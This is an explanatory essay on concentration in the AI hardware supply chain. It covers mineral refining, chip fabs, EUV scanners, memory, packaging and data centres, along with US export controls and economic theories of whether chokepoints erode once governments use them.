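# How AI supply chain chokepoints become spread across several blocs over time

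## The AI supply chain and where control over it lies

The AI supply chain is the series of industries that turn minerals, machinery and electricity into the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Each step, such as refining minerals or making memory chips, is a layer with its own suppliers. In several layers, nearly all supply comes from one company or one country. A government with authority over such a layer can deny its output to others. The United States, for example, restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. China began requiring licenses to export gallium, a metal used in some chips, in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

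Governments have responded to such restrictions by paying for new mines, factories and data centres elsewhere. This spending may give buyers several independent sources, or it may move their dependence to a new place. Telling these outcomes apart requires describing the supply chain's layers and then distinguishing the several meanings of "spread".

### From ore to data centre

One country often mines an ore and another refines it into material pure enough for factories to use. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines 73 per cent of the world's cobalt and China refines 79 per cent of it, according to Akimitsu's economics paper *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gallium occurs in trace amounts in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and refineries recover it as a by-product, so it has no mines of its own.

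Chipmaking machines deposit, etch and print circuits on silicon wafers. The most demanding are lithography scanners, which print most circuit patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and the finest with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV scanners. Factories use these machines to make logic chips, the part of an AI processor that does the calculating. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimates that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic wafers.

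A fast logic chip sits idle unless data reaches it quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed right beside the logic chip, supplies that data. Its three suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the logic and memory into one unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the TSMC process behind today's leading chips, which places the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. The finished product is an accelerator, a chip for the kind of calculation AI models need, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend.

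A data centre houses accelerators with networking, cooling and backup power equipment, and it runs on electricity. Data centres of all kinds, including those for streaming and banking, used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites this International Energy Agency figure and adds that the more immediate problem is local, because a region may lack the substations and power lines for a new data centre even when the country has electricity to spare. Supplying electricity also requires minerals from the start of the chain, since many wind turbines contain rare-earth magnets and grid batteries contain lithium and graphite.

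### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a layer of the supply chain where one company, country or coalition controls nearly all supply, buyers need the product and cannot easily substitute another, and replacing the supply takes years. Market share measures only the concentration of supply, so a supplier can have a very large share without holding a chokepoint.

In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and domestic producers met less than a tenth of demand. When China curbed exports to supply its own people, the United States ran short. *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026), an essay on sanctions and export controls, recounts that American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Hospitals badly needed masks and for some months had no other supplier, but masks take little capital or skill to make, so the shortage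 ended too soon to give China lasting leverage. Refined rare earths take longer to replace. A typical rare-earth mining project takes nine years to reach production, and even if the country broke China's hold in two years, as the US Treasury Secretary hopefully forecast, buyers would be exposed until then.

People easily misjudge how much they need an input, because many inputs are cheap. Akimitsu calculates that a small percentage rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of the cost. If, for illustration, gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost and its price went up tenfold, the chip would cost about 0.9 per cent more, which a chipmaker would hardly notice. Without any gallium, however, the chipmaker could not produce the chip at all. For minerals in computing hardware, the danger therefore lies in losing the supply, and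 price is a poor guide to that danger.

*How to Fight an Economic War* adds the condition that the controlling country must be able to hurt its target without hurting itself much. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that a 30 per cent disruption to the US supply of neodymium, one of the rare earths, would cut US output by 2.2 per cent, or more than $600 billion. A gap that large makes a government more willing to use a chokepoint, but buyers depend on the layer whether or not a government exploits that dependence.

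An input can be scarce without any one supplier controlling it. New American power plants wait about five years for a grid connection, which limits who can build data centres, but no single supplier can refuse electricity to everyone, so Akimitsu gives electricity no concentration score. By contrast, TSMC dominates advanced logic chips, but Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12 per cent of world output in 2025, and they could have outbid phone and PC makers for more. The same four companies used more than 90 per cent of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where a buyer who wanted more had to wait for new capacity. Logic therefore held back AI chip production less than memory or packaging did in 2025, although TSMC could have cut off a logic customer just as effectively.

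### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It adds up the squares of all suppliers' market shares:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one supplier's share as a fraction of the market. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. If three suppliers hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the index is 10,000 × (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 3,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, here about 2.6. US agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

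The table gives scores that Akimitsu compiled for six layers, as of July 2026.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Unit counted | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | Firms | Market tracker; revenue stands in for computing capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | Firms | Market analysts |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | Firms | Market analysts |
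| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | Countries | International Energy Agency, 2024 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | Countries | US Geological Survey, 2025 estimate |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | Firms | Follows from there being one maker |

These figures vary widely in quality. The gallium figure comes from an official statistical series, while the packaging score comes from trade estimates. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI also had to use analysts' benchmarks when it estimated that layer. Shares from market trackers can change from quarter to quarter. A difference like that between 8,100 and 9,804 therefore deserves little weight, but the gap between cloud services and everything below them in the table is too large for such errors to explain.

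Packaging and rare-earth processing both score 8,100 because the leading supplier in each has a 90 per cent share, and 8,100 is the square of 90. Akimitsu squares the shares of named suppliers only, so each figure is a lower bound, and where a source names only the leader, the index adds nothing to the leader's share. The equal scores also cover different kinds of supplier, since TSMC is one company, while China's 90 per cent is the output of a national industry that counts as a single supplier because one government can restrict its exports.

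A concentration score can change greatly depending on whether suppliers are counted by firm, country or bloc. HBM shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent would produce exactly the 4,174 in the table. Combining the two South Korean firms raises the index to about 6,600. Counting South Korea and the United States as one supplier, on the ground that they would refuse a customer together, raises it to 10,000. Akimitsu finds a similar gap at the other end of the chain, among developers of frontier AI models. Their index is near 500 by firm and above 5,000 by country, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

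The index also does not measure how long it would take to replace a supplier. Gallium scores higher than rare-earth processing, but aluminium plants outside China could recover gallium by adding equipment to operating production lines, while a new source of rare earths needs a refinery and often a mine.

### Four things that can spread separately

Where a chip factory or data centre stands, who owns it, whose machines it uses and whose law can stop it can each change while the other three stay the same. When ministers open such a plant, they usually claim that the country now has its own supply, but that claim concerns only where the plant stands.

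A Singaporean company might own a data centre in Malaysia that uses accelerators Nvidia designed in California and TSMC made in Taiwan. The computing power is Malaysian by location and Singaporean by ownership, but the owner could not expand or renew the data centre without American designs and Taiwanese factories. Malaysia has legal authority over the site and Singapore over the owner, while the United States claims authority over the chips.

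International law allows a state to regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines how often these two grounds give different governments authority over the same data centre. It uses public information, up to the third quarter of 2024, on who operated 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the investment value, which the paper uses as a rough proxy for computing capacity. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of the projects, with 5 per cent of the value, though this is probably an undercount because China publishes little. The researchers could not identify an operator for projects with 36 per cent of the value. Some of those operators may also be American,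 so 48 per cent is a minimum for the American share within this sample. A local data centre that a government paid for to escape foreign authority may well still be subject to it.

States can also exert control through the technology inside a plant. An export control bans the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or requires a licence for it, and the US foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods that factories in other countries make with listed US technology. In *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Beaumier and Cartwright (2024) divide the chip industry into four networks, for design, materials, production equipment and assembled chips, and map each country's position in all of them. They show that although the United States accounted for only 13 per cent of world trade in assembled chips in 2019, it could cut the Chinese company Huawei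 off from advanced chips because its central position in design gave it control over chips that other countries made and sold.

A recent US rule brings all four together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which the US export-control agency put into force on 19 November 2026. Advanced AI chips now need a US licence if they are going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or if they are in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the country requirement, subject to reporting. Two neighbouring data centres in Malaysia that order the same chips from the same factory can therefore face different rules because they have different owners.

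Before the rule, Chinese firms could get around the controls by using chips in other countries. ByteDance, TikTok's parent, was working with a firm called Aolani Cloud on systems in Malaysia with around 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which China could not import, according to Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips*.

Within days of the rule, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, and six related entities, citing a risk that they would divert chips to unauthorised users. One of the six, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to a New York Times report cited by Tan (2026) in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Malaysia's trade ministry had operators warned not to host the listed firms, lease them space or provide them with services, as Mustaffa (2026)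 reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. DayOne, a Singapore-based operator that plans to list its shares in the United States, then told its lenders that it was ending its contract with Speedmatrix, which leased 18 megawatts of capacity. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) attributes this account to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources.

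The blacklist bars Speedmatrix from acquiring AI chips without a licence, but it does not by itself shut down machines that are already running. Evicting the firm required a landlord mindful of American investors and a Malaysian government that preferred to cooperate. Richardson and colleagues argue more generally that a legal claim leads to control only with enforcement power, willing companies and agreements between states. American law had effect far beyond US borders in this case, but it might have had less in a less cooperative host country.

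### Blocs and distributed dependence

A bloc is a group of states that would act together to grant or refuse supply, such as the United States and its partners or China and its partners. Deciding which states belong to a bloc means predicting how governments will behave, and the answer can differ between layers of the supply chain or change after an election.

In 2024, Chinese buyers could get high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from more than one maker in more than one country. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, in December of that year. Epoch AI reports that a new round of US export controls then effectively closed the Chinese market. Having several suppliers did not protect these buyers, because one government's rules could stop all of the suppliers from selling to them.

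Distributed dependence is the state in which a buyer can lose any one bloc's supply and still obtain enough from suppliers that the bloc does not control. Suppose a buyer needs N units of an input. Let Q be the total on offer and Q_b the part that bloc b is able to stop. The buyer's dependence is distributed if

Q − Q_b ≥ N for every bloc b.

Suppose a buyer needs 100 units, and blocs A, B and C each offer 60. Losing any one bloc leaves 120, which is enough. But if C's factories cannot run without machines and spare parts from A, then A can stop both its own supply and C's, leaving the buyer with only 60. Each bloc's market share is still a third, and the concentration index is about 3,300 in both cases, so a buyer who reads the trade statistics could miss the difference. Spare capacity also matters. If each bloc offered only 40 units, losing any one would leave the buyer short, even if the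 blocs were fully independent.

A country may meet this condition for one layer and fail it for the next. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly observes that national AI programmes may seek sovereignty in some parts of the chain while relying on foreign providers in others. Brookings (2026), the Washington think tank, recommends "managed interdependence", in which governments map their dependencies layer by layer and then diversify suppliers and partners where feasible. This goal is close to distributed dependence, provided that the new suppliers are not controlled by the same bloc as the old ones.

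Analysts disagree about what happens to a chokepoint once a government starts to use it. Some expect it to weaken, because every refusal to sell gives buyers a reason to pay for an alternative, and *How to Fight an Economic War* warns Washington of this. Others expect chokepoints in the most advanced technology to last, since a rival must catch up with a leader that keeps improving. Still others think control moves to another layer of the supply chain as soon as the old one stops being a chokepoint, much as the tightest shortage in AI chips moved from packaging in early 2025 to memory later that year.

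## Why supply became concentrated in a few places

How long a chokepoint lasts depends partly on how it arose. A government can get a second source of gallium in under two years by paying for a plant. If it pays for a chip factory, the engineers there will still need years of practice to match those at TSMC. Most layers of the supply chain became concentrated for several reasons, though one usually stands out.

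### Leading-edge chip factories

A chip factory, or fab, costs a great deal before it sells anything. The economists Bown and Wang (2024) put the price of a new one at about $20 billion, and the most advanced fabs cost more. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* reports an estimate by the consultancy IBS for a fab that can process 50,000 silicon wafers a month with 2-nanometre technology. (Smaller numbers denote newer generations of manufacturing, which fit more transistors into the same area.) At $28 billion, it would cost $8 billion more than a fab for the 3-nanometre generation. If the owner spreads that cost over five years, it comes to about $9,300 per wafer when the fab runs at full capacity and $18,700 at half capacity. A company therefore needs a lot of orders before it can afford to build one.

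TSMC gets those orders by making chips that other companies design. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) explain in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* that this spares designers such as Nvidia the cost of a fab and lets TSMC pool their orders. About 90 per cent of chip companies now own no fab. Revenue from the pooled orders also pays for expansion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, TSMC built or converted nine fab phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. A smaller manufacturer pays about as much for each fab but has fewer customers to fill it.

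Manufacturers also learn by doing, so their costs fall as they gain experience. Goldberg and colleagues measured this with 17,089 survey responses from chip designers, who reported the prices and quantities of the wafers they ordered between 2004 and 2019. In the researchers' model, the cost of a wafer is proportional to

H^γ, where γ is negative.

H stands for a manufacturer's experience, which is the sum of its past output of one chip generation, a fraction of its output of other generations, and a fraction of what manufacturers elsewhere have made of the same generation. The estimated learning rate is around 22 per cent, which by the usual convention means that each doubling of experience cuts the cost by 22 per cent. A manufacturer with eight times its rival's experience (three doublings) would have costs of 0.78³, or about 47 per cent, of the rival's.

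Goldberg and colleagues found that experience with one generation of chips lowers the cost of making others, which gives an established manufacturer a head start each time the technology changes. They also found that knowledge crosses borders. Latecomers entered the market at lower prices than the pioneers had charged, probably in part because they shared customers and equipment suppliers with the pioneers or had licensed their technology. But companies and governments can withhold this help. The researchers found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and they think this explains why decades of Chinese state support had not brought China to the frontier. Their price data end in 2019 and exclude memory chips, so the 22 per cent figure is only a rough guide to today's AI hardware.

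### Why large chips favour experienced manufacturers

Much of this learning raises the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Tiny defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, and a large chip is more likely to contain one than a small chip. Engineers often estimate yield with a formula that *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) applies to chip design:

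Y = (1 + DA/α)^(−α)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and A is the chip's area. The parameter α describes how defects cluster. When α is low, they fall mostly on a few chips, leaving the rest without any. For 7-nanometre technology, the paper gives a D of 0.09 and an α of 10. The table applies these values to three chip sizes, then repeats the calculation for a hypothetical newcomer with three times as many defects.

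| Chip area | Yield with 0.09 defects per cm² | Yield with 0.27 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² | 91% | 77% |
| 400 mm² | 70% | 36% |
| 800 mm² | 50% | 14% |

If both manufacturers pay the same to process a wafer, the newcomer's cost per working chip is about a fifth higher for the smallest size and three and a half times as high for the largest. AI chips are among the largest. Nvidia's H100 measures about 814 mm², and only 72 fit on a wafer, according to *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025). A manufacturer that competes in small chips can therefore be far from competitive in AI accelerators.

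Designers can reduce the handicap by including spare circuits, so that a chip with a defect can still be sold with the faulty part switched off. This practice makes real yields higher than those in the table. Designers can also use smaller dies (single pieces of silicon). Huawei's main 2025 accelerator had two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while its successor has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield, because it was moving production from TSMC to the less advanced Chinese manufacturer SMIC. At the newcomer's defect rate in the table, the smaller dies would raise the yield from 19 to 36 per cent but leave less silicon for calculation.

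Meanwhile, TSMC, the leader, is still advancing. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that five TSMC fabs were due to begin raising 2-nanometre output in 2026. TSMC says yields are improving faster than they did for the 3-nanometre generation, even though the new transistors are harder to make. This is the company's own account, but it fits the finding that experience carries over.

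### EUV lithography

Even a manufacturer with money and skilled engineers has to buy its EUV scanners from ASML. Other chipmaking machines have more suppliers. Akimitsu puts the combined share of the five largest equipment makers at 70 per cent. EUV differs because each scanner combines several technologies that few companies have mastered. Pham and Scholten (2026) point out in *The Chain of Peace* that ASML depends on two German companies, Trumpf for light sources and Zeiss for optics. ASML's own skill is largely in making such parts work together as precisely as a fab needs.

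A rival would need an equivalent for each of these parts. Specialised suppliers have little reason to develop them for a company without orders, and chipmakers have little reason to order an unproven machine when a fab worth $28 billion depends on it. ASML also learns from its machines in use. Goldberg and colleagues describe how TSMC works closely with its equipment suppliers to solve production problems, and a company with no scanners in factories cannot take part in that work.

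Pham and Scholten argue that money cannot replace decades of accumulated know-how. The lack of a second supplier is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because for most of those decades every chipmaker could buy from ASML and had no need to pay for an alternative. Chinese chipmakers now need one because export controls prevent them from buying EUV scanners.

### Accelerators and their software

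Nvidia supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, according to the estimate Akimitsu uses. Software explains part of this share. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made routines that the company has tuned to its own hardware. To use another maker's chips, a customer may have to rewrite some of that code, tune it again for speed and check that the results still agree. Manufacturing does not explain the share, because Nvidia owns no leading-edge fab and its rivals can also order from TSMC.

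The cost of switching from Nvidia to a rival depends more on the amount of software to be moved than on the number of chips, so large buyers can bear it more easily. If a rival's chips are 20 per cent cheaper and moving the software costs $10 million, a customer who would otherwise spend $50 million on Nvidia chips breaks even by switching. One who would spend $5 billion saves $990 million, and one who would spend $5 million loses $9 million. Google and Amazon buy enough computing power to justify designing their own accelerators and writing software for them. Smaller customers mostly use what already works, and each program they write for CUDA gives the next customer another reason to choose Nvidia.

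Epoch AI considers Huawei's equivalent of CUDA much less mature, so Huawei's chips probably fall further short of Nvidia's in practice than their specifications suggest. Assuming a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, Epoch AI calculates that both can move about the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. For tasks that depend mainly on memory speed, customers who can buy either chip would then choose largely on software. Customers who cannot legally buy Nvidia's chips must pay to move their software to another platform.

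### Memory and packaging

The markets for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging are hard to enter because a mistake in either product can ruin expensive parts made by other companies. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator joins ten parts: two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory. If each part has a 99 per cent chance of surviving assembly, about 90 per cent of the finished packages work, but at 97 per cent only about 74 per cent do. When one part fails, the nine good parts in the package may be lost as well.

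Accelerator companies test a supplier's memory in their own packages, a step called qualification, before they order it in volume. The memory maker may have to change its process and submit new samples, and in the meantime the fab it has built earns little from that customer. When a package fails, the fault may lie in the logic, the memory or the joints between them, so engineers from several companies have to trace it together. This is easier when they are close to one another and to the customer's engineers. TSMC has a further advantage because it makes most of the logic dies that it packages.

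The product also changes quickly. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans to enlarge its packages between 2026 and 2028, from 5.5 to 14 times the area that a scanner can print in one exposure. If a new supplier takes two years to qualify for the current package, its customer may already be using a much bigger one.

### Minerals: where the ore is and where refining happens

To test whether mineral supply is concentrated because the ore is, Akimitsu calculates the concentration index (HHI) separately for reserves, mining and refining.

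| Mineral | Largest holder of reserves | HHI, reserves | HHI, mining | HHI, refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Chile, 18% | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | China, 32% | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | DR Congo, 50% | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | China, 52% | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

The index rises at each step for all four minerals. China refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt but has only about 1 per cent of the reserves. It has a third of the graphite reserves and processes 93 per cent of the graphite. Brazil has roughly a quarter of the reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces little of either. Akimitsu concludes that companies and governments created most of this concentration and could therefore build refineries elsewhere.

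Reserves measure geology imperfectly because they include only ore that companies can mine profitably at current prices. Ferreira and Critelli (2022), in *China's Global Monopoly on Rare-Earth Elements*, reproduce official figures for 2019 that give China 44 million tonnes of rare-earth reserves, or 37 per cent of the world total. Akimitsu's 52 per cent for 2025 is also 44 million tonnes. China's share rose because estimates for the rest of the world fell from 76 to 41 million tonnes. Using the 2019 shares would lower the index from 3,394 to about 2,200, but both values are far below the 8,100 for refining, so Akimitsu's conclusion holds.

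Akimitsu considers cobalt mining the exception because the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the main producer, has half of the reserves. It may not be the only exception, since rare earth reserves score higher than cobalt reserves on the same index. Even for cobalt, geology explains only where the ore is mined, because Congolese ore does not have to be refined in China.

### How low prices drove out other refiners

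Rare earths are one example of refining moving to China. From the mid-1960s through the 1980s, the Mountain Pass mine in California was the world's main source. China invested in research during this period, and in the 1990s it expanded its low-cost exports, partly because it tolerated heavy pollution. Ferreira and Critelli report that producing one ton of rare earths can create 200 cubic metres of acidic waste water and more than a ton of radioactive waste. As China's exports grew, prices plunged, and many Western companies went bankrupt or cut back. Mountain Pass closed in 2002, after regulatory trouble and a spill of contaminated water.

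Ferreira and Critelli interpret this as limit pricing, in which an established producer keeps prices too low for a newcomer to make a profit. They say that Chinese state companies repeatedly flooded the market to keep newcomers out. But they also cite estimates that 50 to 60 per cent of Chinese production was illegal or semi-legal, and note that many miners exceeded their quotas. Some of the excess supply may therefore have come from producers Beijing could not control rather than from a deliberate strategy, although the effect on prices for Western mines was the same.

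Gallium was even easier to monopolise because it is a by-product. Aluminium companies decide how much bauxite to process according to the demand for aluminium, and any gallium they recover is a sideline. The market is also so small that a few new plants can easily oversupply it. At the average price of US imports in 2025, $580 a kilogram, the world's annual output of about 900 tonnes would cost some $520 million, less than 2 per cent of the price of one 2-nanometre fab.

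*De-risking Gallium Supply Chains*, by Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, traces China's dominance in gallium to its aluminium policy. Subsidies and tax breaks helped Chinese aluminium output grow from 4.2 million tons in 2000 to 40.2 million in 2022, and the government required producers to install the capacity to extract gallium. Gallium output rose from 22 tonnes in 2005 to 444 tonnes in 2015, which created a glut and made prices erratic. Kazakhstan stopped primary production in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016, according to the US Geological Survey's *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). Each closure made sense for the company, but together they left buyers with almost no alternative to China.

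Investors hesitate to return partly because China could respond to any new plant by selling much more gallium at low prices. By Schnebele's figures, China can produce about 1,600 tonnes a year but makes only 900, so its idle capacity is nearly six times the total capacity of all other countries. A plant takes just 12 to 18 months to bring into production, according to the price-reporting agency Fastmarkets, but experts told the agency that investors would need some form of price support first. High prices outside China offer little reassurance because they result largely from export restrictions that Beijing can lift.

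New refineries would struggle to compete even if nobody deliberately undercut their prices. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* finds that refineries outside the leading country cost from 20 to more than 150 per cent more to build and about 50 per cent more to run. They have fewer equipment makers nearby, operate on a smaller scale and need time to refine their process before high-tech customers will certify the product. Only one company outside China sells the equipment for one process used to make high-performance rare-earth magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

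Economists disagree about how much of China's advantage comes from subsidies. The OECD found that Chinese companies received three to eight times as much state support as their foreign competitors, with aluminium and semiconductors among the most heavily subsidised industries, according to the South China Morning Post's *China rejects OECD report*. Beijing called the report one-sided. Goldberg and colleagues concluded that China's support for chipmaking was not unusual for the size of its market. Both results can be true, because the OECD compared companies across many industries, while Goldberg and colleagues compared countries within one. The policy database that Goldberg and colleagues used also omits aid from Chinese local governments, which provide much of the country's support for chipmakers.

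### Data centres

Data centres are less concentrated than chips or refined minerals, but they still cluster. An AI data centre requires a great deal of capital, mostly for equipment that the owner could install almost anywhere. Servers make up about 60 per cent of a large AI data centre's lifetime cost, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Akimitsu cites, and electricity is a small part. If electricity were a tenth of the lifetime cost, a site with power 30 per cent cheaper would save the owner 3 per cent, which could easily be less than the gain from opening a year earlier.

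Companies therefore look for places where they can get power soon. The wait to connect a new American power plant to the grid has grown from under two years in 2008 to five years, and a new transmission line can take four to eight years to build. These delays have made sites with spare grid capacity valuable, even where electricity is not especially cheap.

A service that has to respond instantly works better from a data centre near its users, while a company can train a model far away from them. Established clusters attract more data centres because they already have fast network links, experienced contractors and trained staff. But each new data centre uses some of the local power supply, and once that runs out, the next project has to wait or go elsewhere. Data centres therefore tend to spread out, unlike chip factories.

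### What could undo each cause

| Cause | Clearest example | What could undo it | Mainly produced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a plant | Leading-edge fabs | Money, and orders to fill the plant | Markets, after early state support |
| Experience and yield | Leading-edge fabs | Time, and knowledge from abroad | Governments and markets |
| Many specialised parts in one machine | EUV scanners | Knowledge, time and a committed customer | Markets |
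| Software for one maker's chips | Nvidia accelerators | Demand from buyers who will pay to move | Markets |
| Qualification by customers | HBM and packaging | Time, and a customer's cooperation | Markets |
| Low-cost refining | Gallium, rare earths | Money, and buyers who guarantee a price | Governments and markets |
| Location of ore | Cobalt mining | Demand for other materials | Geology |
| Grid access and clustering | Data centres | Time and money for power lines | Governments and markets |

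Governments mattered most when these industries were young. In 1965 the US military bought 72 per cent of the integrated circuits that American companies produced, and it required its contractors to share technology. Taiwan's government built a pilot chip plant with the American company RCA and later transferred the technology to new companies, including TSMC. But Goldberg and colleagues estimate that between 2004 and 2019 every other country in their sample subsidised chip production more than Taiwan did. They infer subsidies from cost differences they cannot otherwise explain, so the estimates are uncertain, but the results suggest that TSMC kept its lead through scale and experience after the state had funded its start.

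Changes in demand can weaken even a concentration that geology created. Cobalt-free batteries grew from about 10 per cent of the electric-car market in 2020 to more than 55 per cent in 2025, so carmakers now need less cobalt from Congolese mines than they otherwise would. The owner of a new leading-edge fab can't avoid its requirements through a similar substitution. It needs tens of billions of dollars, enough customers to fill the plant, several years to raise the yield and scanners that only ASML can supply, and a subsidy provides only the money.

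## The view that chokepoints wear out when they are used

People who expect a chokepoint to wear out once a government uses it rest their case on four premises:

1. A cut-off, or a believable threat of one, shows buyers and their governments how dependent they are.
2. They become willing to pay more than the ordinary market price for an alternative, because it also insures them against the next cut-off.
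3. With customers who will accept a costlier or inferior product, the alternative supplier gains the scale and experience it lacked.
4. By the time the restriction ends, buyers have already paid for the new plants and tested the new products, so some of them never go back.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Buyers who pay for an alternative gain nothing if it never works, and a supplier whose customers all come back has lost only a few years' sales. The premises also don't specify how quickly a chokepoint wears out. If it takes thirty years, a government deciding what to do about this year's AI chips can treat the chokepoint as permanent.

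### From Hirschman to Chatham House

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* is the classic account of power through trade. It traces this power to asymmetry. If one country needs the trade more than its partner does, the partner can threaten to stop it. Hirschman also devised a measure of how concentrated a country's trade is, which led to today's concentration index (HHI). The book explained how dependence creates power but not how that power might end. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman treated this as a shortcoming and called for attention to the forces that work against dependence.

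In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states that control the hubs of worldwide networks can spy on other users or cut them off. In an essay on how targets respond, Ruggi considers switching suppliers the most potent response in the long run, because the target keeps the goods and escapes the threat. But Farrell and Newman also identified the main obstacle to switching, which is that some networks become more useful as more people join, so new rivals have little to offer. Chinese and Russian rivals to SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, have both struggled to win users. Farrell and Newman's work therefore gives stronger reason to expect that states will look for alternatives than that they will succeed.

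*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, states the view most plainly for AI chips. It calls it outdated to see American chips as a permanent chokepoint and concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". Smugglers reportedly bring restricted chips into China through third countries, and developers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek get more out of the chips they have by improving their algorithms. Countries also compete increasingly on how widely they use AI, and smaller models are often enough for that.

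Circumventing a chokepoint does not necessarily erode it, however. A smuggled Nvidia chip still comes from Nvidia and TSMC, so its buyer depends on them as much as before. A more efficient algorithm reduces that dependence, because a developer who needs fewer chips can manage with a smaller supply from elsewhere, unless the developer uses the saved computing power to train a larger model.

In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, argues that US controls have sped up Chinese work on alternatives and reduced American companies' market share and revenue, leaving them less money for research. If he is right, the controls also slow American progress.

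### A model of threats and insulation

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model the argument as a game. One dominant state, the hegemon, supplies a service to firms in many other countries. The main example is financial services such as payment systems. Each of these countries also has a home alternative, and its firms can use both.

The hegemon's service improves as firms anywhere in the world adopt it, while a home alternative improves only as firms in its own country do, so it is efficient for most of the world to share one system. But sharing it keeps the home alternatives small and of poor quality, so a firm that loses access to the shared system has little to fall back on. Economies of scale thus create both the gains from trade and the dependence. Pooling orders at TSMC has much the same effect in chipmaking, since it makes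 TSMC's wafers cheaper for everyone and leaves rival factories short of orders.

The governments move first. Each one taxes, subsidises or restricts its own firms' purchases and cannot change these policies later. The hegemon then makes every foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer, in which the firm must pay or make some other concession to keep its access. Finally the firms produce with whatever inputs they still have.

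A firm's inside option, V, is what it earns with access to everything. Its outside option, V°, is what it earns without the hegemon's service. It accepts a demand that costs it T only if

V − T ≥ V°.

The most the hegemon can extract is therefore V − V°, and this gap is its power. It can widen the gap by making its own service more valuable or by making the alternatives worse. In the model, it does both and pushes firms to use home alternatives less than would be best for the world.

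Each government foresees that the hegemon will take the whole gap, leaving its country with V° however good the hegemon's service is. It therefore tries only to raise V°. Every purchase from the hegemon takes business away from the home alternative and makes that alternative less productive, so in the basic model each government bans the hegemon's service outright and subsidises its own.

Suppose a firm earns 100 with the hegemon's service and would earn 40 without it, because the home alternative has few users. The hegemon takes 60 and leaves the firm 40. If the firm's government bans the service and the home alternative grows, the firm earns 70. The government chooses the ban, the hegemon gets nothing, and the world loses 30.

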